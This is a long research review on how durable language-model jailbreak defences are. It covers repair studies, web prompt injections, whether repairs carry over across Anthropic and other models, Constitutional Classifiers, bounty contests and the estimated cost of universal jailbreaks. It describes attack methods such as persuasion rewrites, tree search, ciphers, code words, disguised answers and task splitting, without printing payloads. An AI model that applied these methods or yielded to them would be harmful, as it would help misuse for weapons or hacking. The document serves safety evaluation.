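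The researchers looked at cases where an attack broke a player's defense and the player changed it within a week. They compared later attacks from the same family on that player with those on everyone else over the same periods.

| Target of the attacks | Success before the change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The player who changed the defense | 52% | 22% |
| Other players | 25% | 26% |

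The second row matters because an attack can weaken for reasons unrelated to the repair, such as an update to the underlying model. Such an update would probably have lowered the attack's success against other players too, but that rate barely moved. The effect of the repair is the change for the repaired target minus the change for everyone else:

(22 − 52) − (26 − 25) = −31 percentage points

This simple subtraction could mislead, because the attacks before and after the repair came from different break-ins. Chen and colleagues repeated it on the 203 break-ins for which they had attacks on both the repaired player and other players in both periods. In this comparison, the repair lowered attack success by 24.5 points (95% interval roughly 13 to 36). A handful of heavily used families account for much of this estimate, although leaving out any one of the five most influential didn't change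 it greatly.

The benefit shrank as the attacks became less similar to the original. It was 47.4 points for the exact text that had broken the defense, 37.8 for very close copies and 16.5 under a looser definition of a family. The exact text still worked in 36% of later attempts, down from 86%, so many of the players' repairs were incomplete even against an attack they could read word for word.

When the victim of a break-in returned to the game within a week, they changed their defense 78% of the time, and 32% of the time they did so within an hour. But victims returned that soon after only 27% of break-ins, so 21% of all break-ins led to a change within a week. Against unchanged defenses, later attacks from the same family succeeded 55% of the time.

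The study followed each defense for only seven days after the break-in, so it measures how much repairs helped at first, not how long they lasted. Players also chose when to repair and attackers chose whether to return, so other differences may have affected the result. The defenders had an easier job than a company does, because a defense had to accept only one code and a player could block almost everything else without inconveniencing anyone.

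Victims who saw an attack in full also learned how to use it. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players tried 10.0% on somebody else within a week, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. Most of this reuse happened within a day. Attack texts that players had received before first using them made up 8.9% of the attacks in the analysis but 23.2% of the successful ones.

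Repairing one account therefore does little to stop an attack. The victim may be safer, but the attack still works on others and may have gained another user. Chen and colleagues suggest testing reports that describe the technique without quoting the text, or that release the text only after the victim has made the repair. Both could slow the spread of attacks, but victims might also take longer to understand what went wrong.

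### Evidence on current models

No published study appears to have tracked a single filter or patch on a current model over calendar time. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still lists continuous testing and automatic detection of changes in behavior as open problems. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learns from newly detected attacks, but it reports results by number of updates, not in days or weeks. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that 11 published attacks generally worked less well on newer models, but it compares different models rather than tracking one safeguard over time.

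*To Survive, I Must Defect* (2025) tested one jailbreak on popular open models every month, and the jailbreak's average success rate stayed above 86%. This is good evidence that a jailbreak can keep working for months against widely used models. But each month's test used a new sample of models, so the result doesn't show how long any particular safeguard lasts.

The most recent data measured in calendar time cover prompt injections on the web. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and found injections on 9,676 pages. Among those pages with older copies in the Internet Archive, 93% already contained an injection three months earlier, 77% six months earlier and 66% a year earlier.

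These percentages make injections look more durable than they are, because the sample excludes any that were added and removed before October 2025. When the researchers reloaded pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections they had found in the pages' ordinary content were gone.

An injection can also stay online without working. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 of the injections. Small open models followed the injection in 4.2% of trials and closed commercial models in 0.6%. The test did not include complete agents, which have other safeguards but can do more harm when they fail. Many of the injections came from website owners trying to deter or identify AI crawlers, and those owners may have little reason to check whether an old one still works.

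## Do repairs carry over to the next model?

Old jailbreaks mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 when OpenAI released a new version. OpenAI may have repaired the weaknesses they exploited, but a new version also includes many changes unrelated to safety, and any of these can disable a jailbreak that depends on particular wording. A real repair should also stop close variants and keep working after later updates, whereas a jailbreak that failed by accident may work again after a few edits or in the next version.

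Suppose the bakery's developer switches the chatbot to a new model, and the story about the retired baker no longer produces the lemon cake recipe. The developer may have trained the new model to refuse such stories. Or the retraining may have slightly changed which stories the model refuses, so that one about a retired pastry chef now works. The new model might also be bad at following the story's instructions. *JailMeter* found that smaller models sometimes resisted complicated jailbreaks better than larger ones because they lost track of the task and gave answers useless to an attacker.

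### Three Anthropic models under the same attacks

For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with the same 7,826 harmful requests. Another language model wrote the attacks. Five judge models, each from a different company, then reviewed each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four found the answer harmful.

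All three models faced two families of attack. In tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a request and develops only the most promising ones, for up to three rounds. In the persuasion attack, it rewrites the request only once. Across both families, attacks succeeded most often against the newest model, Fable 5.1, at 8.19% of attempts, compared with 5.76% against Opus 4.8 and 2.72% against Fable 5.

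Many attempts got an empty reply, which can't count as harmful. Fable 5 returned nothing in about 44% of attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. The table shows success rates with and without those attempts.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings and other fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
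| Tree search, without empty replies | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, without empty replies | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fixed disguises hardly ever worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, the only two models that faced them, so the protection against these well-known tricks seems to have carried over from one to the next. Tree search worked about equally well on both models when they replied, so Fable 5's advantage came mostly from not replying. But Fable 5.1 was nearly 14 times as easy to persuade as Fable 5, even when both replied.

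Franco concludes that Fable 5.1 became worse at resisting persuasion, and that the change under tree search mostly reflects how often the models replied. But an attacker who gets no reply has still failed, and some of the empty replies may have been Fable 5's classifiers working as a safeguard. The rates over all attempts are therefore the better measure of protection, while the rates without empty replies are more informative about the model's own training.

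A developer can also deliberately give up some protection to reduce false positives. In the system card for Fable 5.1, a report published with the model, Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch. This could be one reason Fable 5.1 replied more often, though neither source tests the connection.

The changes also varied by subject. Requests for help developing exploits succeeded in 21.9% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. Requests about psychological manipulation succeeded in 45.6% of attempts on Fable 5.1, the highest rate for any subject on any of the three models. In the child safety category, tree search's success rate fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, but persuasion's rose from 0.1% to 4.6%, so the overall rate barely changed. If Anthropic had worked on this weakness, as Franco suspects, the repair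 seems to have helped against tree search but not persuasion.

The study can't show whether the June repair to Fable 5 carried over. Franco first reported the Fable 5 results in June 2026, before the repaired model returned on July 1, so those tests probably used the unrepaired version. Attacks on cybersecurity topics succeeded only about 1% of the time on Fable 5.1, but they had rarely succeeded on Fable 5 either.

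### The attacker changed as well

The main weakness of the comparison is that Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and Qwen3.8-27B wrote those on Fable 5.1 some months later. If the newer attacker is more persuasive, Fable 5.1 would look less robust than Fable 5 even if the two were equally robust.

Franco gives three reasons to think the attacker doesn't explain the whole gap. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. A better attacker should have improved both kinds of attack by similar amounts, but the gap was much larger for persuasion. And a better attacker should not have made tree search less successful on child safety requests.

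The argument about similar improvements is weaker than it looks. The persuasion attack gets one try, so its success depends heavily on the quality of the writing, whereas tree search gives a mediocre writer several chances. Franco also writes that the two Fable models were equally vulnerable to tree search once empty replies were removed, but the study's rates are 9.74% and 12.07%. Retesting Fable 5 with the newer attacker would settle the matter, but Franco hasn't done so. Fable 5.1 is probably easier to persuade than Fable 5, but nobody knows by how much.

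Other limitations affect the size of the figures. A fast automatic scorer selected which attempts the judges would see, so the results omit any success it missed. For tree search, this scorer also changed between rounds. Franco tested the models without all the monitoring and filters a finished product may have. Those safeguards would probably lower the success rates.

Developers have also found in their own tests that a new version can improve overall but become more vulnerable to some attacks. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more vulnerable when an attacker writes the start of the model's answer or places harmful instructions before the conversation.

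### How the judges changed the counts

An apparent change between two models can also come from how researchers count successful attacks. The June version of Franco's study used three judges and required two of them to agree. It counted 1,620 successful attacks on Opus 4.8 and 702 on Fable 5. The revised version used five judges, required four votes, and counted 1,315 and 620. The totals fell by 19% and 12%, although the models' answers were the same.

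The old panel was lenient because one judge approved 99% to 100% of the attempts it reviewed, so an attack almost always needed only one more vote. The new panel has an unusually strict member, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged 20% of the reviewed answers harmful, compared with 58% to 67% for the other four. When Gemini votes no, an attack counts only if the other four all judge the answer harmful.

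The choice of threshold even affects which model looks weakest.

| Success rate by votes required | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | All 5 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model at every threshold, so Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 under every voting rule. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule, because Opus 4.8 looks slightly weaker if one or two votes are enough.

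In one set of attacks on Opus 4.8, the panel of judges confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that the automatic scorer had flagged. Without the panel, the measured success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.66%.

The judges can make mistakes too, and nobody has checked their verdicts by hand on a large scale. Franco read a sample of answers that all five judges had found harmful, and about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning but then gave the harmful information. A reviewer who read only the opening lines would have classified them as failed attacks.

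*JailMeter* compared several published judging methods on answers that people had labeled. The method from *JailbreakRadar*, in which Chu and colleagues tracked attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, caught nearly all the real successes, but only about 24% of the answers it counted as successes were real. Another method, StrongREJECT, caught only about 26% of the real successes. *JailMeter* introduces a competing method, which may have influenced the choice of test. Still, with differences this large, attack success rates on two models are hard to compare unless the same method judged both.

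### Old jailbreaks on new models

Trying old jailbreaks on each new model is a more direct test of whether repairs carry over. The company 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and catalogs them. Hall reports how many worked on three Anthropic models.

| Model | Old jailbreaks that worked |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 130 |
| Opus 4.8 | 91 |
| Fable 5 | 11 |

0DIN's count fell by 30% from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 and by 88% from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. The second drop agrees with Franco's finding that fixed disguises worked less often on Fable 5 than on Opus 4.8. But 0DIN's test of Fable 5 ended early, when Anthropic suspended access three days after the release, so the count of 11 for that model is a minimum.

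Hall doesn't give the size of the catalog, how often a jailbreak had to succeed to be counted, or whether 0DIN tested the same jailbreaks on every model. The counts also don't include rewordings, so some of the 80 jailbreaks that seem to have stopped working might succeed again after small edits. Old jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 regained most of their effectiveness when researchers added typing errors.

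0DIN also sells a scanner that tests models against known jailbreaks, and the article advertises it. The company therefore benefits if readers believe that old jailbreaks are still dangerous, though the steep fall in its counts makes the danger look less alarming.

A known jailbreak can also keep working on a new version of a model. *Security Stress Test* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak developed for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on the new model without any changes. Overall, attackers with little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area FAR.AI tested, including chemical and biological weapons.

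Developers' general approach to safety may carry over more reliably than individual repairs. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (2026) found Claude Sonnet 4.5 the most resistant of four models and Pixtral Large the most vulnerable, with GPT-5 and Qwen Omni in between. The previous generation of the same four families had ranked in the same order. But the prompt affected the outcome more than the model did, so a good ranking is weak evidence that a model will resist a specific jailbreak.

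### How much depends on chance

A developer usually trains a language model in two stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text produces a base model, and post-training teaches the base model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Both stages involve chance. In pretraining, for example, a random seed can set the model's starting weights and the order of the training text.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much this randomness affects which jailbreaks work. They took 75 small base models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 collections of text. They then made two versions of each base model, with safety training that differed only in the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. Each model answered every one of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

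For every pair of models, the researchers calculated the correlation between how often each prompt got past one model's refusals and how often it got past the other's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two success rates rose and fell together perfectly. They corrected the correlations for the noise from having only 20 answers per prompt. They also counted how many of the prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model did so on the other.

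| What the two models share | Correlation | Reliable prompts that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Same text, separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither text nor pretraining run | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Two copies from the same pretraining run broke on nearly the same prompts. Copies from separate runs broke on considerably different prompts even when the runs used identical text, and also changing the text added little difference. The pattern held for all 25 collections, at two smaller model sizes, and with different safety training data.

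The most effective attack changed too. The researchers compared 91 templates, each of which wraps a harmful request in a particular kind of jailbreak. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs from the same pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same text.

Reusing the seed doesn't solve the problem. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed, the resulting models correlated with the originals and with each other at only 0.844 on average. Tiny variations in the processors' calculations seem to be enough to produce a model with different weaknesses.

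Part of the difference lies in how strongly each prompt activates the model's internal refusal signal. In one experiment, researchers set this signal's strength on every prompt to match that of a model from another run. Separate runs had been less correlated than copies of the same run, and the change closed about half of that gap. The experiment covered only models trained on one collection of text, but it suggests that separate runs learn to refuse somewhat different prompts even from the same safety training.

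Chance had a much smaller effect on how often attacks worked overall. The most successful 10% of prompts on one model were only about 7% less successful on a model from another run. This helps us judge whether 0DIN's old jailbreaks failed because of repairs. If the catalog were a random sample of jailbreaks, a new pretraining run would stop some and let others through, so about the same number would work. Chance would lower that number only if 0DIN had collected the jailbreaks because they worked on the earlier model.

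Even then, at a carry-over rate of 60.9%, about 55 of the 91 jailbreaks that worked on Opus 4.8 would still work on Fable 5, far more than the 11 that 0DIN found. Better safeguards probably explain much of the difference, though the shortened test may explain some. The smaller fall from 130 to 91 could be due to chance. The comparison is rough because models as large as Anthropic's may behave differently.

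The largest models in the study had only 1 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns, and all came from one family. The researchers also counted any answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was useless. Their automatic judge missed many refusals, which raised the average success rate to 52.8%, compared with 27.8% after correction. The judge's errors probably don't explain the main result, because the gap between copies and separate runs also appeared in 1,200 answers that two of the researchers labeled by hand.

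### What developers should retest

Chang and colleagues suggest that developers may need to attack-test a model again after a new pretraining run, even if the data and safety training stay the same. Repeating the old attacks would show whether known jailbreaks have started working again. But the most effective attack on the new model may be one that hardly worked on the old one, so the developer also needs people or automated systems to look for new weaknesses.

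An update that keeps the same base model may need as much testing as any other. Copies from one pretraining run broke on very similar prompts, but those copies had been trained on the same safety examples in a different order. A real update usually changes the examples too, which could create new weaknesses. Outsiders also can't tell from a version number whether the developer has changed the base model or only the later training.

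Developers should also report results by attack family and subject. An average over all attacks on child safety would have hidden both Fable 5.1's improvement against tree search and its decline against persuasion. Using the same attacking model and judges for both versions would make it easier to tell what had changed.

None of these tests shows directly whether a repair caused an old jailbreak to fail. A fairer test would compare jailbreaks that the developer had tried to block with similar ones it had never seen. If both groups stopped working equally often on the new model, retraining in general would be the more likely cause. If the jailbreaks the developer had tried to block failed much more often, and reworded versions of them failed too, the repairs had probably carried over.

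### Older versions and released weights

Improvements to a new model don't protect older models that are still in use. Companies often keep older versions running because customers have built software around them. An older model can even be part of the newest product. For example, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5 blocks. This may be an acceptable risk because Opus 4.8 is less capable, but 0DIN found 91 jailbreaks that worked on it.

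A developer can retire an old model that runs on its own servers or put a newer classifier in front of it, but it can't do either for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Mcmurchie (2026) predicts in a forum post, *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, that today's best models will be trivial to jailbreak by 2035, while some of their abilities, especially in biology, will be as dangerous as they are now. The prediction is speculative, and Mcmurchie is mainly worried about future open models with similar abilities.

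People who have a model's weights can remove its refusal training, so they may not need a jailbreak. Both Qwen models that wrote the attacks in Franco's study were open-weight models modified this way. Later versions of Qwen may refuse such work more reliably, but the modified copies will still write jailbreaks for anyone who has them.

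## Have the strongest safeguards become harder to break?

Developers can't recall a model that people have downloaded, but they can keep strengthening the safeguards on models they run themselves. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company has rebuilt several times since early 2025 as people found ways past them. For a few dangerous subjects, experts now need hours or days to jailbreak the best-defended models, compared with ten minutes for an earlier leading model. But attackers are automating the work, which could make jailbreaking easier again.

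### Classifiers trained from written rules

The "constitution" in the name is a written list of rules for what the classifiers should allow and block. Sharma and colleagues' rules on chemical weapons allow explanations of household chemicals but forbid help with purifying restricted ones. The bakery's developer might allow questions about why lemon curd sets but forbid revealing the quantities in the lemon cake.

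A language model without safety training then writes requests and answers for every item on the list. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples, puts some into the form of known jailbreaks, and uses an automated attacker to generate more. It trains the classifiers on the results, along with ordinary messages they should allow. When a new threat appears, the developer can add a rule and generate new examples without waiting to collect real ones.

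The first version withstood its paid attackers but refused far too much ordinary traffic to be a product.

Anthropic tested a more practical version with 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers running. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That increase in refusals, about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, was not statistically significant.

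### A week of public attack

Those 10,000 jailbreaks were static attacks, so from February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic also let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and they received automated feedback on whether each answer was detailed enough.

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. On the sixth and seventh days, three individuals and one team of two did, and Anthropic paid the four winners a total of $55,000. It judged that only the team had found a universal jailbreak. One of the others came close, but had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the method for some of the other questions. The most successful attacks used familiar ideas, including ciphers, role-play and harmless code words for dangerous chemicals.

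Among people who got past at least one question, Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 exchanges and about 3,700 hours of work. Altogether, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours on the demo. The effort behind the single universal jailbreak therefore differs almost threefold depending on which group one counts, and neither total shows how long the winning team took.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. A criminal has no grader and might have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in a real product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and patched the weaknesses those users found. The result of about six days is therefore a rough estimate of how long a strong safeguard lasts when thousands of people attack it and nobody repairs it.

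### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares two that came out six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests about misusing biology in the first model and over seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. These appear to be the two tests Davies described in *State of Jailbreaks*.

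The expert broke the first model with a jailbreak that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second. Much of the increase may therefore come from ordinary patching, which blocks known attacks, so attackers have to find new ones. Most of that work also has to be done only once. After one person has spent seven hours finding a jailbreak, others may be able to use it in minutes until the developer blocks it.

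The comparison covers only two unnamed models, possibly from different companies, so it can't establish a general rate of progress. It also measures experts' time, and the Institute expects a novice would need far longer.

The Institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Safeguards also varied widely between companies. Some recent models could still be broken with basic jailbreaks that anyone could find, while others took specialists many hours to break. The Institute attributes most of this difference to how much work each company puts into its defenses and which models it chooses to protect. In a public contest, general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

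Experts also needed much less time to break the same model when they asked about something other than biology, and some models answered certain harmful requests without any jailbreak. A classifier trained to recognize biological weapons may not detect other harmful requests. Biological weapons are also easier to screen for than hacking, because fewer people have a legitimate reason to ask for the blocked information.

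### The January 2026 version

By early 2026, Anthropic had redesigned its classifiers to stop the two classes of attack that had beaten the first generation: scattered requests and disguised answers. Disguised answers had worked because the classifier that checked them didn't have access to the rest of the conversation. For example, if a customer told a bakery's chatbot to call lemons "bricks" and sugar "sand", its answer would look like building instructions to that classifier.

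Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation. To cut computing costs, they then put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it. In the final version, this first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the protected model's internal activity. The probe adds almost no computation, and it makes different mistakes from a separate classifier, so an attacker has to fool both.

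Paid attackers tested each design on eight questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a jailbreak counts as high-risk if, for more than five of the questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Answered all eight | Computing cost, compared with first generation | Ordinary traffic refused |
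|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version seems nearly four times as strong as the first generation, but that estimate depends on a single jailbreak. At the first generation's rate, attackers would be expected to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts, and there is about a 12% chance that they would find one or none. The evidence is better for the three newer designs combined, which had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This comparison is also approximate, because one attacker's attempts are not independent and Anthropic changed the questions and rewards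 between rounds.

The time needed to find a jailbreak rose less clearly. The four jailbreaks that got answers to every question on the first generation took an average of 27 hours each, by the attackers' estimates. The one that did so on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. The only high-risk jailbreak on the final version took 30 hours and didn't get answers to every question.

The reduction in false positives is also smaller than it appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with an earlier 0.38%, but their own rebuilt copy of the first-generation design refused only 0.073% of traffic. The clearest improvement is that the classifiers now add only about 1% to computation by Anthropic's figures, down from 23.7%, which makes it much easier to run them on every conversation.

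Contest participants can also miss jailbreaks that exist. Nobody in the paid program found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Even a successful jailbreak can leave the attacker with worse answers. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of difficult science questions, and it got 74.2% right. With two of the jailbreaks that scatter requests and disguise answers, its score fell to 32.3% and 49%. Someone trying to make a weapon might not be able to tell which answers were wrong. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

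### Attacks in the first half of 2026

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had found universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. The institute said the attack on Anthropic's system took about 660,000 queries and cost about $330.

The Institute's human experts had also recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026. The shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened since the seven-hour test, because that test covered biology rather than hacking, and the article doesn't mention whether the new jailbreak was universal. The Institute gives its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problem and report back.

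### Fable 5's safeguards before release

Anthropic extended the same combination of probe and classifier to cover hacking in Fable 5. It trained both mainly on long tasks in which the model acts as an agent, because those would let criminals attack on a large scale.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 makes an unusually direct forecast that leading experts would need several days of nonstop attacks to break the model's safeguards. The company also promised to update the safeguards quickly if a universal jailbreak became public. Several groups tested the safeguards before the June release.

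| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | A few hours | A jailbreak that got answers to single questions about hacking |
| UK AI Security Institute | About two more days | Some steps of longer attacks, but not reliably whole ones |
| Public contest | About 1,000 hours and 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks that each worked on one task |
| Private contest | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
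| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Five days to adapt an earlier attack | A working exploit for a flaw in the Firefox browser, and some simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs, a testing company | About 20 hours | No success on a ransomware task |

None of these tests produced a universal jailbreak that could reliably complete long hacking tasks, but the Institute's work was still under way. The Institute also warned that the times from this work were not comparable with those from its other tests, so the "few hours" cannot be compared with the earlier ten minutes and seven hours.

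The contests are weaker evidence than their size suggests. The public one used Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable 5 itself. Unlike real attackers, contestants couldn't send automated requests through Anthropic's programming interface or return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block.

Trajectory Labs' result is more informative about patches. The company's specialists had built their attack against an earlier version of the safeguards, and they needed five days to make it work on the version Anthropic released.

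Trajectory Labs also spent about five days trying to apply the Institute's February attack to the new safeguards. It got some answers to single questions and made limited progress on longer tasks, but found no universal jailbreak. This is good evidence that a cheap attack on one system may not be cheap on the next. However, the Institute might have done better with its own attack, and the target had changed from biology to hacking.

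Anthropic's own automated test allows a more direct comparison between models. A version of Opus 4.7 without safety training tried to get each model to complete a set of short hacking tasks. The attacking model could send up to 400 messages and go back whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

The attacker and the tasks were the same for all three models, so the safeguards probably account for most of that fall. But Anthropic had repeatedly trained the classifiers on attacks from its own automated attackers. The safeguards may therefore stop this kind of attacker better than one built by somebody else, which is the danger Nasr and colleagues warned about.

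Another outside partner tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful hacking requests, and none worked. Hall reported that 11 old jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day. Both findings could be correct if Hall's jailbreaks got answers on subjects that the new classifiers don't cover.

Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 three days after its release because of the bypass that Amazon's researchers had found. The company described the bypass as "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (Willison, 2026).

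### What a jailbreak cost in July 2026

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organization FAR.AI, estimates the dollar cost of attacking four companies' models, using the same test for each. FAR.AI split known jailbreaks into basic parts and built a program that recombines them automatically. FAR.AI then ran several hundred thousand prompts and estimated how much an attacker using the program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one subject.

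| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all subjects tested, $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found, probably over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found, probably over $14,000 |

The test covered chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive threats as well as hacking. The gap between the weakest and strongest models was more than 200-fold, compared with 40-fold between the two models the Institute tested. GPT-5.6 Sol's result shows that Anthropic isn't the only company whose safeguards can withstand this kind of attack.

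The $14,000 figure applies only to FAR.AI's program, which assumes an attacker with little skill. FAR.AI found that an expert who learned from each result could find ten times as many universal jailbreaks for some models. The Institute's February attack had beaten an earlier Anthropic system for about $330. So a different method might break the strongest models for much less than $14,000.

A separate claim of a universal jailbreak, also from July 2026, is harder to assess because the method is unpublished. Outsiders can't check how many requests it works on or whether it gets past the classifiers. The dispute over Pliny's claim, which SecurityWeek reported on in June, was also about whether the jailbreak got past the classifiers.

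Anthropic later wrote that it had found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a secret universal jailbreak, because secrecy lowers a jailbreak's rating on Anthropic's severity scale.

### Fable 5.1 in September

Fable 5.1 resisted automated hacking attacks about as well as Fable 5, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1. Anthropic changed some of the tasks and reran the test on both models, so the September results can be compared with each other but not with the 5% from June.

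Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests. It never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but it reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic decided one of these was permitted behavior. In the other ten, the testers split a forbidden task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten sessions eventually led to a working exploit, with a less capable model supplying the parts Fable 5.1 wouldn't.

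Splitting a task in this way is difficult to stop, because Fable 5.1 never saw the target or the overall goal. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done comparable work unaided. If so, Fable 5.1's help added little, but the company reports no test of this. Giving the weaker model the same tasks without Fable's help would test it.

The security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 200 questions, half of them harmful and half with both good and bad uses. The attacker got useful information on only two, both from the second half. This result is particularly valuable because Gray Swan designed the tasks independently.

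Anthropic had also changed what the safeguards were supposed to block. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, whereas Amazon's researchers had to use a bypass to get Fable 5 to do something similar. The change should help defenders, and it contributes to the drop in false positives. But some behavior that counted as a failure in June was allowed in September. Comparing jailbreak counts from before and after such a change can make safeguards look stronger when only the rules have changed.

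Outside the specially protected subjects, the new model gave harmful responses slightly more often than Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5. Anthropic tested both on clearly harmful requests from 16 policy areas, without the classifiers or any added instructions. The share of harmless responses was 97.1% for Mythos 5 and 94.7% for the new model. With the instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website, the new model's share rose to 99.5%.

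Anthropic's reviewers also found Fable 5.1 somewhat more likely than Fable 5 to accept a legitimate-sounding framing for a harmful request, such as an academic exercise. This supports Franco's finding that the newer model was easier to persuade. The company's strongest safeguards stayed about as strong between the two releases, while the model's own refusals became a little weaker.

### How much protection the rising cost provides

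The strongest safeguards have become harder to break in the subjects that the best-defended companies have chosen to protect. The evidence comes from a government institute, an independent nonprofit and several testing companies, as well as from Anthropic. Public jailbreaks that once took minutes to apply now mostly fail in these subjects, and specialists need days to develop attacks that work. Someone with dangerous intentions but no jailbreaking experience would probably give up or go elsewhere.

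A safeguard that delays attackers can be valuable even if it eventually fails. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so any dangerous ability will sooner or later be available from models with weak safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the leading models create an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments and companies can prepare before models with that ability become cheap and common.

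This protection covers only a few subjects. Fable 5's special classifiers screen for hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model, and work on building rival AI systems. Someone who wants help with fraud or psychological manipulation mainly faces the model's own refusals. On manipulation requests, Franco's attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded almost half the time.

Concentrating on these subjects is reasonable because a single successful jailbreak there could do far more harm than in most others. But a developer who reports a 40-fold improvement in one subject shouldn't claim it for the whole model. The availability of other companies' models also limits the protection. In July, a jailbreak cost $58 for someone whose request Grok 4.5 could answer well enough, however strong Fable 5's safeguards were.

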